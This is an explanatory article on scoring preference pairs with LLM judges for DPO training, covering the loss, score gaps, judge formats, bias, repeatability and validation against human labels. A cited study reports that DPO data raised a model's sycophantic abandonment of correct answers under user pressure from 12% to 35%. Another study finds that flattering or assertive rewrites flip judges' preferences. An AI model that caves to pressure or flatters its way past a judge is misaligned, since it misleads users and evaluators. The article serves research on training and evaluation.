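# Scoring chosen and rejected responses with an LLM judge in preference optimisation

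## Preference pairs, judges and the score gap

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example contains a question and two responses, one marked as better, and training makes the better response more likely relative to the worse. This usually comes after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and then to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Because people are slow and expensive at comparing responses, developers often use another language model, the judge, to score each response or pick the better one. The gap between the judge's two scores may measure how much the model can learn from a pair, but that depends on how training uses the gap and what text the judge was given.

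### Where the two responses come from

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). A person, a judge or a fixed rule assigns the labels "chosen" and "rejected", and the labels can be wrong.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, the method on which most of the work described here builds. In its recipe, both responses come from the base model, which is the model to be trained, and human annotators choose the better one. Two samples from one model tend to be similar in length, format and phrasing, so content is the most likely reason for preferring one of them.

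Other recipes give up that similarity to get a better chosen response. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, took chosen answers to coding problems from a stronger model, GPT-4o, and kept only those that ran correctly. Every rejected answer failed at least one unit test, so these pairs needed no judge. The rejected answers came from either the model in training or a smaller one, and those from the smaller model worked better. For a 14-billion-parameter model, success on held-out problems rose from 59.7% to 63.3% as the share of rejected answers from a 1-billion-parameter model went from none to all.

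The chosen response can also be a gold answer, written from a document that the model should learn. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) paired such answers with the model's own replies to the same questions and marked every reply as rejected. About two thirds of those replies agreed with the gold answer on the facts. In those pairs, training lowers the probability of a correct answer because its length or wording differs from the gold answer's.

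Some developers label preference pairs by origin, always marking the stronger model's response as chosen, instead of judging each pair. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, compared the two methods on the same pairs, which had one response per prompt from Gemma-2-9B and one from Mistral-7B. In the version labelled by origin, Gemma's response was always the chosen one. In the other, a reward model, which is a network trained to output a quality score, decided each pair and scored Mistral's response higher about 30% of the time. They trained a small Llama model on each version and tested it on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed GPT-4 model. The small model's length-corrected win rate was 14.2% before training, 20.0% after training on the pair-by-pair labels and 10.3% after training on the labels by origin.

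Labelling responses as chosen or rejected by which model wrote them is used at large scale. It teaches any difference between the two models, including unwanted ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the DPO data of the open model OLMo 3. In 125,000 pairs, the chosen response comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. In another 125,000, GPT-4.1 picked the winner and loser from the outputs of 23 models. A further 10,000 pairs are multi-turn. The larger Qwen model abandons correct answers under user pressure 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on the origin-labelled pairs alone raised OLMo's rate of doing so from 12% to 35%, and training on them with the labels swapped lowered it to 0.6%. The pairs labelled by GPT-4.1 produced less than half the rise that the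 full dataset did.

### From a preference to a loss

DPO starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden quality, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring response $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

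The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

Before DPO, developers fitted a separate reward model to the preferences and then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a penalty for drifting away from the base model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this penalised problem has an exact solution. The best model multiplies the base model's probability for each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the new and the old probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Within a pair that term cancels, so the reward model drops out and a loss on the language model itself remains:

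$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to response $y$ after prompt $x$. The starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the base model. Most papers call it the reference model, which is unrelated to a reference answer. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the training objective penalises drift from the starting model. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives its common range as 0.03 to 0.1. The logarithms are natural, and training minimises the average loss over all pairs. The DPO margin, $\Delta$, is how far training has moved the log-likelihood difference between the chosen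 and the rejected response from its starting value. Some papers include the factor $\beta$ in the margin, so published numbers may not be directly comparable.

The loss can fall while the model still gives the rejected response the higher probability, because the margin $\Delta$ measures change from the starting model. As an invented example, suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that the starting model gives the chosen response a log-likelihood of −42 and the rejected one −30. The rejected response is often much more likely at the start when the chosen one comes from another source. Before the first step, the model in training is the same as the starting model, so $\Delta = 0$, $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ and the loss is 0.693. If training then moves the two values to −40 and −36, the difference between them goes from −12 to −4, so $\Delta = 8$, $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$ and the loss is 0.371.

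Suppose instead that training moves the values to −46 and −42. The difference is again −4 and the loss is again 0.371, but both responses have become less likely. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out that in DPO the margin can grow while the likelihood of the chosen response falls. A rising margin in a training log is therefore poor evidence that the model has become more likely to produce good answers.

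The size of each update also depends on the margin. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient for a pair is weighted by $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which is 0.5 at the start and 0.31 once $\Delta$ reaches 8 in the example. Pairs the model has already learned to separate count for less. The weight is calculated entirely from the model's own probabilities, without any judge's score.

### The score gap is not the DPO margin

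The score gap is the judge's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. If a judge scores them 9 and 3 out of 10, the gap is 6. The gap measures something different from the margin, although both are differences between a chosen and a rejected response and a larger value of either sounds better.

| | Score gap | DPO margin |
|---|---|---|
| Computed from | the judge's scores for the two texts | log-likelihoods under the model in training and the starting model |
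| Unit | points on the judge's scale | units of log-likelihood, without a fixed limit |
| Before training | whatever the judge's scores give | exactly 0 for every pair |
| During training | stays the same | changes as the model changes |
| If the judge also reads the source text | may change | stays the same while labels and model do |

The score gap and the DPO margin are easy to confuse because papers use similar names for them. Rafailov and colleagues call $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ an "implicit reward", so a difference between implicit rewards sounds like a measure of quality. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects training pairs by that difference, which is the DPO margin times $\beta$. Huang and Goyal's "reward margin" is the difference between an external reward model's scores, so it is a kind of score gap. Checking the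 formula for $\pi_\theta$, which appears in the DPO margin but not in the score gap, helps to tell which quantity a paper is using.

The score gap and the margin a model learns through DPO can be only weakly correlated, so confusing them can do harm. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose responses carry scores from LLM evaluators. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with standard DPO put the two responses in the labelled order for 71% of test pairs, but the correlation between its margins and the score gaps was only 0.29. The model had therefore learned a fair amount about which response was better but rather little about how much better it was. The score gaps themselves may be partly responsible for the weak correlation. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 which of two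 pairs showed the stronger preference, its answer matched the order of the UltraFeedback gaps in 75.4% of cases, excluding ties.

### Standard DPO uses only the sign

The DPO loss uses the judge's preference but not its scores. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) lists the two responses in an arbitrary order and writes the preference as a label $Y$, which is +1 if the first response won and −1 if it lost. The loss is then $-\log\sigma(Y d)$, where $d$ is $\beta$ times the margin computed in that order. Scores of 9 and 3 give $Y = +1$, and so do scores of 7 and 6, so in the worked case the loss is 0.371 for both. If the judge had preferred the other response, the same model state would give a loss of 1.171, and training would push the model in the opposite direction.

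In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe that a preference label alone doesn't show whether both responses are good, both are bad, or only one is good. A developer would want the model to imitate both responses in the first case and neither in the second. The score gap supplies only part of the missing information. Scores of 9 and 8 have the same gap as scores of 3 and 2, so anyone storing judge results should keep both scores.

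Under standard DPO, then, the size of the gap can matter only before the loss, when developers use it to decide which pairs to train on or how often to repeat them. Letting it act inside the loss requires a different loss. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, demand a larger margin where the preference is stronger. In its simplest form their loss is

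$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta - \alpha\,(s_w - s_l)\big)$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores of the chosen and the rejected response and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the demand. With $\alpha = 0.1$ in the worked case, the pair with a gap of 6 has a loss of 0.60 and the pair with a gap of 1 has a loss of 0.40, so training works harder on the first. The judge's scale now matters too: a move from a 10-point to a 100-point scale would multiply the offset by about ten unless $\alpha$ shrank to match.

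Using the gap this way helps, but the benefit varies. Chittepu and colleagues found that a model trained with the gap as an offset beat the standard DPO model on 61.3% of prompts, as scored by a reward model, while using the gap to multiply each pair's loss gave only 53.7%. On AlpacaEval, the offset model scored 12.4% and the standard model 11.7%, a difference within the margin of error. Pan and colleagues, who kept the standard loss and varied the data, found that the gap mattered less than the quality of the chosen response. Widening the gap while holding the chosen responses fixed added only 0.8 to 1.4 points on AlpacaEval.

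*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no preference label with a soft label, which is a probability. A judge can supply this probability through repeated verdicts, a direct numerical answer, or the probabilities it assigns to the words for each verdict. If every label is yes or no, the paper's loss reduces to the standard DPO loss.

### What judges do

LLM judges label preference pairs, check existing labels, and compare the trained model with the base model. The same prompt can be used for all three tasks, but a score means something different in each.

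When an LLM judge labels preference data, its preference decides which response is chosen and which is rejected. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese language model, describes building DPO pairs from the ratings of a judge that writes a short justification and then scores each candidate response from 1 to 10. If the higher-scored response always becomes the chosen one, the score gap is positive by construction, so positive gaps are not evidence that the labels are right. When the judge prefers the worse response, the pair trains the model to favour it too.

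When a judge is used to check existing preference labels, those labels come from another source, such as a human annotator, a gold answer, or the identity of the stronger model. The score gap can then be negative, which means that the judge disagrees with the label, so the share of negative gaps shows how often they disagree. Yamamoto and Kawahara used a judge to find factually correct answers among their rejected responses, scoring each from 0 to 1 for factual agreement. They trained in the usual direction on pairs where the score was below 0.5 and reversed the preference for the rest, with a weight that balanced the two groups so that differences of style would cancel out.

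To compare models, the judge reads their answers to questions outside the training set. It compares the trained model's answers with the base model's, or compares each model's answers with those of a common opponent. Neither answer is labelled chosen or rejected. The result is an average over many questions, such as a win rate, and does not describe any single training pair, but it can still reflect the preferences used to build the training data. Chittepu and colleagues' reward model was trained on UltraFeedback, the source of their training pairs, so they repeated the comparison with an independent reward model and got the same ordering.

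### History

Language models supplied preference labels before DPO appeared in May 2023. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model generated preference data on safety and harmlessness, and people wrote only the rubric. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert recalls that developers took until about that autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work, and that models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then brought it into wide use.

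### What the judge can read

A judge needs at least the question and one response, and most prompts add criteria. The LLM-jp-4 judge assesses usefulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and specificity, and its instructions forbid lowering a rating merely because the model's reasoning is short. These criteria don't give the judge a way to check accuracy, so it has to rely on what it learned in training, which is little help with private documents or recent news.

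Developers can supply the missing knowledge as a reference answer or as the source text. A reference answer is a response that they know or assume to be good. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had stronger models write reference answers and told the judge to check the candidates' facts against them. The source text is the document or passage to which a response should be faithful. It is the evidence itself, whereas a reference answer is an interpretation of the evidence that leaves things out and may contain errors.

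For example, a passage might say that a bridge closed in March 1911 after a flood weakened two of its piers. The question is why the bridge closed, and the reference answer is "Because of flood damage." One response says that a flood weakened two piers in 1911, and another says that a flood weakened three piers in 1912. Both agree with the reference answer, so a judge given only that answer cannot tell which is correct. A judge that also has the passage can, if it finds the right sentence, which is harder in a long document. A judge relying on the reference answer may also mark down a response for giving a reason that the document supports but the reference answer omits.

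Yamamoto and Kawahara decided whether to give the judge the document based on the type of question. For questions about a single fact, such as a name or a date, the judge received only the question and both responses. For questions about a character's motives or the causes of an event, it also received the document, because a rejected response could give different reasons from the chosen one and still be right. The chosen response in each pair was the gold answer, so the judge had a reference answer even without the document.

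## Choosing a scoring format and checking that it is repeatable

Developers also have to choose how the judge reports its verdict, and the choice matters most when the two responses are close in quality. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had 13 models judge six answers to each of 650 questions, both by scoring the answers separately and by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5-Chat's scores and comparisons agreed on 78% of pairs when the answers came from six models of very different ability, and on 42% when a single model had written all six. No other judge did better on this harder set, which is the one that resembles preference pairs sampled from one base model.

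### Pointwise or pairwise

In pointwise scoring, the judge scores each response in a separate call, so four responses to a prompt need four calls and none benefits from being shown first. Developers can store the scores, subtract them to get a score gap, and reuse them in other pairs. The typical failure is a tie, where two responses of different quality get the same score and the pair has no label.

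In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better response, which is all that standard DPO needs. Four responses form six pairs, or twelve calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders. A verdict alone gives no score gap, but the prompt can also ask how strong the preference is. Verdicts that depend on the order of the responses or contradict each other are signs of failure. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions in UltraFeedback. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C in 10.8% of samples, and the 70-billion-parameter version did so in 7.6%.

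Their main experiment tested whether irrelevant changes to an answer can change a judge's preference. Four open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, judged pairs of answers to MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions. Another model was then told to make the losing answer sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing the facts, and the judges evaluated the pair again. The preference flipped in about 35% of pairwise comparisons but only 9% of comparisons between absolute scores.

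That result favours pointwise scoring, but Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that pointwise scores can miss most of the differences that matter. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring response counted as its choice. Its scores tied in 67% of comparisons between responses to the same prompt, while the reference labels tied in only 16%. Its choices captured 21% of the possible gain, where picking at random gives 0% and always picking the best response gives 100%. Landesberg then took 7,000 pairs and asked the same judge directly which response was better. Ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the captured gain rose from 21% to 61%, partly because the pairs included some very easy controls.

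Both findings can hold because pairwise comparison is more sensitive to any difference between two responses, whether or not it matters. Suppose a judge's impression of response A is worth 7.8 points and its impression of response B 8.1, and B really is better. Rounded to whole numbers, both score 8, while a direct comparison correctly picks B. Someone then rewrites A in a more confident tone, raising it to 8.2. The comparison now wrongly picks A, while both scores still round to 8, which hides this false difference just as it hid the real one.

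The tie rates in the two papers fit this explanation. On answers that Tripathi and colleagues had matched in quality, absolute scores tied for 85% to 93% of pairs and pairwise verdicts for 2% to 7%, although the prompt allowed ties. A tie was the correct result for those pairs. In Landesberg's data, the reference labels often differed where the scores tied, and the pairwise judge reached 78.5% accuracy on those pairs. The papers also used different judges. Tripathi and colleagues planted their distractors, so the 35% is not an estimate of how often ordinary pairs mislead a judge.

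Pairwise comparison doesn't always recover the lost signal. In a smaller test, Landesberg ran all six comparisons among four responses. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, the comparisons captured 12% of the possible gain, while pointwise scores captured 26%. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, the comparisons captured 69% and pointwise scores 80%.

Whether pairwise or pointwise scoring works better for preference pairs probably depends on where the responses come from. Two samples from the base model tend to share a style, so a pairwise judge has few superficial differences to distract it, while pointwise scores are likely to tie. A gold answer and the model's own reply differ in length and tone, which favours pointwise scoring. A reasonable compromise is to score every response individually, then compare only the tied ones, in both orders.

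### The scale and the expected score

A wider scale doesn't necessarily give finer scores. Landesberg's judge could choose any number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and rounding its scores to 20 levels left the results almost unchanged. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, found even stronger bunching with the small model GPT-4.1-nano, where 61% of 480 scores on a scale from 0 to 1 were exactly 0.85. A histogram of the scores or the share of tied pairs quickly reveals such bunching.

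Some ties are correct, so developers should look at where they occur. Sood compared pairs of responses to the same prompt and found that the judge tied 12 of 14 pairs when both responses came from near-identical models, but only 2 of 20 when one came from a model instructed to be unhelpful. Describing what each part of the scale means may help to spread the scores. The judge prompt in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) does this for each fifth of a 100-point scale.

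The expected score gets finer results from the same scale. Before it outputs a score, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The usual method takes the most likely score and throws the rest of the distribution away. The expected score weights each score value $s$ by its probability $p(s)$:

$$\bar{s} = \sum_s s\,p(s)$$

Suppose that a judge on a 10-point scale produces these probabilities for the two responses of a pair:

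| Score | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | 0 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 8 | 8.05 |
| Rejected response | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 8 | 7.50 |

For the chosen response the sum is 7 × 0.20 + 8 × 0.55 + 9 × 0.25 = 8.05. Both responses have a most likely score of 8, so the usual score gap is 0, but the gap between their expected scores is 0.55. The usual gap does not reflect that the judge leaned towards 9 for the chosen response and towards 7 for the rejected one.

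The evidence supports using the mean of the judge's distribution rather than its most likely value. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases across a range of judges and settings. Using the mean doesn't guarantee fewer ties, however. Tripathi and colleagues also weighted scores by token probability and still report identical scores for most matched pairs, so either they rounded the results or nearly all the probability fell on one value.

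To compute an expected score, developers need the judge's token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. They should keep only the tokens that are valid scores and rescale their probabilities to sum to one. A score of 10 needs care because some models write it as two tokens.

Where the probabilities are unavailable, developers can average several sampled scores. Landesberg tried this on 500 prompts with five samples per response. The share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Breaking a tie can still rank the wrong response higher, so an expected gap of 0.02 shouldn't count as a preference. Rescaling the scores afterwards can't break ties, because any formula that depends only on the score gives equal results for equal scores.

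### One overall score or several criteria

A single overall score takes little compute, and the developer doesn't have to decide how much each quality counts. The judge sets the weights instead, and it may set them differently for different pairs. Feng and colleagues tested the effect of fixing the criteria by having judges write them once per question and apply the same list to every pair of answers. The rate of inconsistent verdicts fell by 16.1%, which suggests that shifting criteria cause some of the inconsistency.

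Separate scores for accuracy, completeness and clarity show where the gap between the chosen and rejected responses comes from. A chosen response that leads by three points on accuracy teaches the model something different from one that leads by three points on tone. The developer has to decide how much weight each criterion gets before looking at the results, because otherwise they could pick the weights that produce the answer they prefer. A common failure is the halo effect, in which the judge's general impression of a response drives all its scores. If the scores for different criteria nearly always rise and fall together, they carry little more information than one overall score.

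Detailed criteria help most where the right verdict follows from a policy. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, gave small Qwen 3 models a written rubric for each part of RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known winners. For the 4-billion-parameter judge, the rubric raised accuracy on safety questions from 84% to 95%. It raised accuracy by about one point on reasoning questions and lowered it by two on ordinary chat.

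Changing the criteria can also change many individual verdicts while the average score barely changes. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) kept two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts from the benchmark Arena-Hard fixed and varied only the instructions to the judge, GPT-4.1. Criteria that put accuracy first changed the outcome (win, loss or tie) on 26.9% of prompts, but moved the average score by only half a point out of 100. Most of those changes were noise, since rerunning the original instructions changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts. After allowing for the noise in both setups, Yorke attributes 6.7 percentage points to the new criteria.

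### Reasoning before the verdict

Asking the judge to reason first uses more tokens and can make it more accurate. Jayarao and colleagues ran their judges with and without Qwen 3's thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. For the 4-billion-parameter judge, thinking raised accuracy by 10.5 points and took 1.8 times the computation, while adding seven worked examples to the prompt raised it by 4.5 points and took 8.2 times the computation. Thinking also raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the responses were reordered from 83% to 91%. The smallest judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on difficult chat and on safety questions even with thinking on.

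In other experiments, judges did worse when they reasoned before scoring. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, judges that answered directly beat judges that reasoned first in 30 of 40 cases when the score was the mean of the judgment distribution. On 300 of Landesberg's prompts, telling the judge to think step by step lowered accuracy from 39% to 35% and used about 45 times as many tokens.

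Two differences may explain the conflict. Qwen 3 learned to reason during training, whereas the experiments with negative results only prompted the judge to reason. The expected score is also useful only when the judge spreads probability over several scores. Once the judge has written that a response deserves a 7, nearly all the probability falls on 7, so the mean adds little to the verdict. A sensible starting point is therefore to let a model trained for reasoning think and then read its final verdict, and to take the expected score from an ordinary model without asking for reasons.

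Answering without reasoning can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. When Yorke asked GPT-4.1 for the verdict alone, a rerun changed 5.6% of outcomes, compared with 21.2% when the judge reasoned first. But ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts, and a judge that always answered "tie" would be perfectly repeatable but useless for choosing between responses. The shorter prompt also left out several other instructions, such as to look for errors, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause of these changes.

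### Position bias and order swapping

Position bias is a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Feng and colleagues showed three judges 1,120 pairs of responses in both orders. Swapping the order changed which response the judge preferred for 25% of pairs with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and 76% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

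The standard remedy for position bias is to judge every pair twice, once in each order, and combine the verdicts. Arena-Hard's judge chooses among five verdicts, which Yorke codes from −2 to 2. Suppose the chosen response comes first and the judge finds the first response slightly better, which scores +1 for the chosen response. In the second call, the rejected response comes first and the judge again finds the first response slightly better, which scores −1 for the chosen response. The average is 0, a tie. With only the first call, the developer would have recorded a win that came entirely from position.

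If the second call had returned a tie, the average would have been +0.5, and the developer would need a rule for it. Yorke counts any positive average as a win. A stricter rule accepts a win only if both orders agree, which leaves fewer but more reliable labels. Dropping every pair on which the orders disagree also leaves an easier set than the original, so the number dropped is worth recording.

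Putting the responses in random order takes less compute. It removes the bias from an average over many pairs, but each label still depends on one order. Always putting the chosen response in the same place is the worst arrangement, because position bias then pushes every verdict in the same direction and can be mistaken for agreement with the labels.

Even strong judges are inconsistent on close pairs. In the full test by Feng and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-Pro gave inconsistent verdicts when the order was reversed on 7% of pairs with answers from different models, and on 25% of pairs with answers from the same model. GPT-5-Chat did so on 14% and 44%. These rates include random variation between calls as well as position bias. Human annotators were inconsistent on 15% and 33% of pairs, but a different person judged each order, so their rates also include disagreement between people.

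### One call or several

A judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt. Part of this variation comes from temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature zero the model should always pick the most likely token, but models on shared servers still vary slightly because the arithmetic can depend on which other requests the server processes at the same time.

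Yorke used a fixed version of GPT-4.1 as the judge in three runs at temperature zero, with both orders judged each time. The average score stayed between 52.8 and 54.0, but two runs gave different outcomes on 21.2% of prompts on average. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes largely cancelled. An average over many prompts can therefore be stable enough to compare two models even when the individual verdicts are too noisy to label pairs.

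Close calls changed most often. A rerun changed 43% of exact ties and about 5% of the outcomes with the clearest preferences. Most changes were into or out of a tie, and the winner and loser swapped places on only 2% of prompts. Yorke chose two models of nearly equal strength, which made close calls common. Yorke also cites a concurrent experiment in which four judges changed between 0.13% and 9.7% of their verdicts.

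Repeatability also depends on the task. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions with lists as answers, an open judge scored 9,045 answers from each of three models five times. Between 86% and 90% of the answers got the same score every time. Scoring was less stable in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), where a judge scored eight attempts at transcribing each of 39 tables three times. All three scores matched for 69% of the attempts, but the same attempts scored highest every time for only 41% of the tables. A change in one of the eight scores can change which attempt ranks first, so developers who build pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses should test whether that selection is repeatable, as well as the scores.

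*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how many repeats a stable verdict needs. Two small OpenAI models compared pairs of good answers to 29 questions 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority. A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 about 87% of the time. Taking the majority of 3 verdicts raised this to 90%, and the majority of 11 raised it to 95%. For the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 repeats. Setting the temperature to zero cut the share of minority verdicts to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other.

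Repeat runs also show how large a score gap has to be before it is reliable. In Yagubyan's data, repeated scores for the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on a 10-point scale. If the errors on the two responses are independent, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.6 × √2, or about 0.85. A gap from single calls can therefore be two standard deviations, or 1.7 points, away from its long-run average, so a gap of 1 is weak evidence. Averaging five scores for each response reduces the 1.7 to about 0.8.

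Repeating the scoring only for close cases saves most of the judge calls. Landesberg simulated scoring every response once, then rescoring only the top two when their scores were close. This kept 87% of the benefit of scoring every response five times, with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

Averaging repeated runs of a judge reduces random error but not bias, so a judge that is too harsh will still give scores that are too low. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that the temperature setting accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation across repeats but barely changed how severe each judge was.

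### One judge or a panel

A panel combines the verdicts of several judge models and in theory can be much more accurate than a single judge. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority verdict is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. If all three are wrong on the same pairs, the majority verdict is right only 80% of the time.

Actual judges seem closer to the second case. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used human-labelled data from seven benchmarks to compare LLM judges with classifier-like models, which return only probabilities for the permitted answers. On graded criteria, the two kinds of judge agreed more with each other than with the human labels. Passing a classifier's uncertain cases to an LLM judge gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the best possible cut-off for "uncertain".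 Larger models from the same companies repeated the errors of the smaller ones.

In tests by Feng and colleagues, panels of judges improved consistency only a little. On close pairs, a panel of three strong judges was inconsistent 24.5% of the time, compared with 25.0% for the best of them alone. With three weaker judges, inconsistency fell from 41.5% to 40.0%. Letting copies of one model debate before the verdict was riskier. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, debate raised inconsistency on close pairs from 39% to 65%. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, it made verdicts more consistent on close pairs but less consistent on easy ones.

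A second judge may be more useful for flagging doubtful pairs than for adding a vote. In Yagubyan's test the two judges preferred the same response on 76% of the questions, so about a quarter of the results depended on which judge the developer had picked. Pairs on which judges disagree are good candidates for human review, but some of the pairs on which they agree also need human checks, because judges often make the same mistakes.

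### Measures of agreement

The share of identical verdicts is the simplest measure of agreement, but it can flatter a judge when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose that a human and a judge each prefer the chosen response in 90 of 100 pairs. They would agree on 82% of pairs by chance alone, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

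Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the two agree on 84 of the 100 pairs, kappa is 0.02 / 0.18 = 0.11, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Preference data often has this imbalance, because most labels are right and the faulty ones that a check should find are rare.

A kappa value is hard to interpret without a comparison value. Yorke used weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than near misses. GPT-4.1 agreed with its own reruns at 0.76, and three different judge models agreed with one another at 0.44 to 0.55. It is fairer to compare those lower figures with 0.76 than with a perfect 1, since even the same judge didn't reach 1 when rerun.

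Krippendorff's alpha also works for numerical scores, more than two raters and missing ratings:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For scores, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between ratings of the same response, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between all ratings in the data, whichever response they belong to. If a human scores three responses 8, 5 and 2, and a judge scores them 10, 7 and 4, then $D_o$ is 4, $D_e$ is 16.8 and alpha is 0.76. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, because the judge's scores are always exactly 2 points higher. That offset lowers alpha, and it matters when responses are scored against a pass mark. It cancels out in the difference between two responses' scores, so a judge with a middling alpha may still be suitable if its only task is to compare two responses.

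The intraclass correlation, another common measure, is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between responses rather than from noise or disagreement between raters. Yagubyan reports values of 0.58 and 0.77 for repeated scores from the two judges. Nearly all the responses in that test were good, with averages above 9 out of 10. The same noise would give higher values if the responses varied more in quality.

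Other reliability statistics have the same weakness. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) computed one of them, KR-20, for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and got 0.522. Error-free verdicts on the same responses gave 0.523, so the low value came from the set of responses and not the judge. Computing the statistic on the human labels too is an easy way to catch this.

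Correlation over a whole dataset can instead overstate how well a judge compares responses to the same prompt, which is the only comparison that matters for score gaps. Landesberg's judge had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall but only 0.27 within prompts. Some prompts get poor answers from every model, and a judge can raise the overall correlation by recognising those prompts, even if it can't tell which answer to a given prompt is better. Adding deliberately unhelpful responses raised the overall correlation to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling close responses apart.

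### Validating a judge on human labels

These consistency checks don't show that the judge is right, so the last step is to compare its judgements with people's on a sample of the actual data.

1. Draw about 200 pairs at random from the data that the judge will score, and add extra pairs from any source or question type that matters separately. With 200 pairs and 80% agreement, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. With 50 pairs it is 11.
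2. Have two people label each pair independently. Hide which response is labelled chosen, randomise the order, allow ties and give the annotators whatever documents they need to check the facts. Their agreement with each other is the standard for the judge, and a third person can settle disagreements.
3. Use half of the pairs to choose the prompt, scale and criteria. Keep the other half for the final test, because a prompt tuned on a sample will look better on that sample than elsewhere.
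4. Run the judge on the held-out half with exactly the settings planned for the full dataset, at least three times, and in both orders if the format is pairwise. Record the share of ties, the share of verdicts that change with the order and the share that change on a rerun.
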